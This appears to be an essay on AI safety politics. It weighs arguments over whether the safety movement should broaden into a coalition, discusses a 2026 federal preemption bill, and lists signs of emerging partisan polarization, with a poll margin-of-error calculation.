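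Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader movement. In a 2025 survey that the article cites, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Meanwhile, an industry super PAC network reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the movement can't match that money unless it joins forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. These people may also come to worry about existential risk, since someone who thinks unaccountable companies are taking too many risks with children may readily believe that they are taking risks with everyone.

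The policy commentator Anton Leicht replies that a movement that tries to address everybody's concerns could stop addressing catastrophic risk. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and the groups that take part will decide what the law contains.

Leicht later gave an example in *The Flood*. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 offered real safety gains in exchange for preemption. By Leicht's account, prominent safety groups rejected it, partly because they had allied with child-safety groups, unions and populists who would never accept preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to school shootings and did not mention the bill's safety provisions. Leicht worries that other politicians will now hesitate to propose a compromise.

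The groups had bet that a better deal would come. That looks reasonable so far, because Trahan now wants stronger rules than those in the June draft, although no law has passed.

The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. The essay objects to opinions about zoning and foreign wars, while Transformer argues for including other harms from AI. An advocate could follow both by campaigning on AI and children while saying nothing about housing. They still disagree about whether the movement should take on AI's everyday harms, and the answer probably depends on the harm. Toscano and Stone found that both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children, so that cause may bring in allies without dividing the parties. Limits on data centers divide the parties more and would tie AI safety more closely to one side. Job losses are harder to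 judge, because voters of both parties fear them but may disagree about the remedy.

Leicht would instead like to see many separate safety groups, each speaking to its own part of the political spectrum. Opponents could then no longer attack AI safety as the project of one small network. The groups would sometimes fight each other, which Leicht welcomes, though a skeptical senator might take their disagreements as a reason to do nothing. Putting more money into one channel might not help much. Leicht says that even $19 million could not win a New York primary for Alex Bores, the movement's best-known candidate, and that the spending made other politicians wary of the subject.

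### Signs of an early split

Several signs would suggest that a party split was forming:

- **A widening gap among attentive voters.** Democrats and Republicans who follow politics closely should move apart while the national average still looks calm.
- **Disagreement about the danger itself.** A gap over regulation may reflect old differences about government. A growing gap over whether AI could cause a catastrophe would suggest that people are fitting their beliefs to their party.
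- **Trust that changes with the president.** If Democrats and Republicans exchange views of CAISI's test results after an election, they are judging the president and not the tests.
- **Sponsors who leave.** Republicans might withdraw from bills on frontier models, or refuse to sponsor the same text they supported a year earlier.
- **Primary attacks.** Candidates would start to accuse rivals in their own party of disloyalty for supporting safety tests.
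- **One-sided money.** Companies or safety donors that now support candidates in both parties would move nearly all of their spending to one.
- **Repeal in the states.** Republican states might drop AI rules that their own legislators wrote, without any new evidence that the rules had failed.

The first sign is also the hardest to measure. If a poll includes *n* people from each party and about half of each group supports a rule, the margin of error for the gap between them is roughly:

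*1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)*

In a poll of 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, the margin of error is about 7 points for the gap between the parties and about 10 points for a change in that gap between two such polls. If only a quarter of each party follows politics closely, the poll includes only 100 such people from each party, and the gap between these two groups would have to change by about 20 points before a pollster could be confident that the change was real. To detect polarization earlier, a pollster would need several thousand respondents, the same question in each poll, and a separate question about how closely people follow the news.
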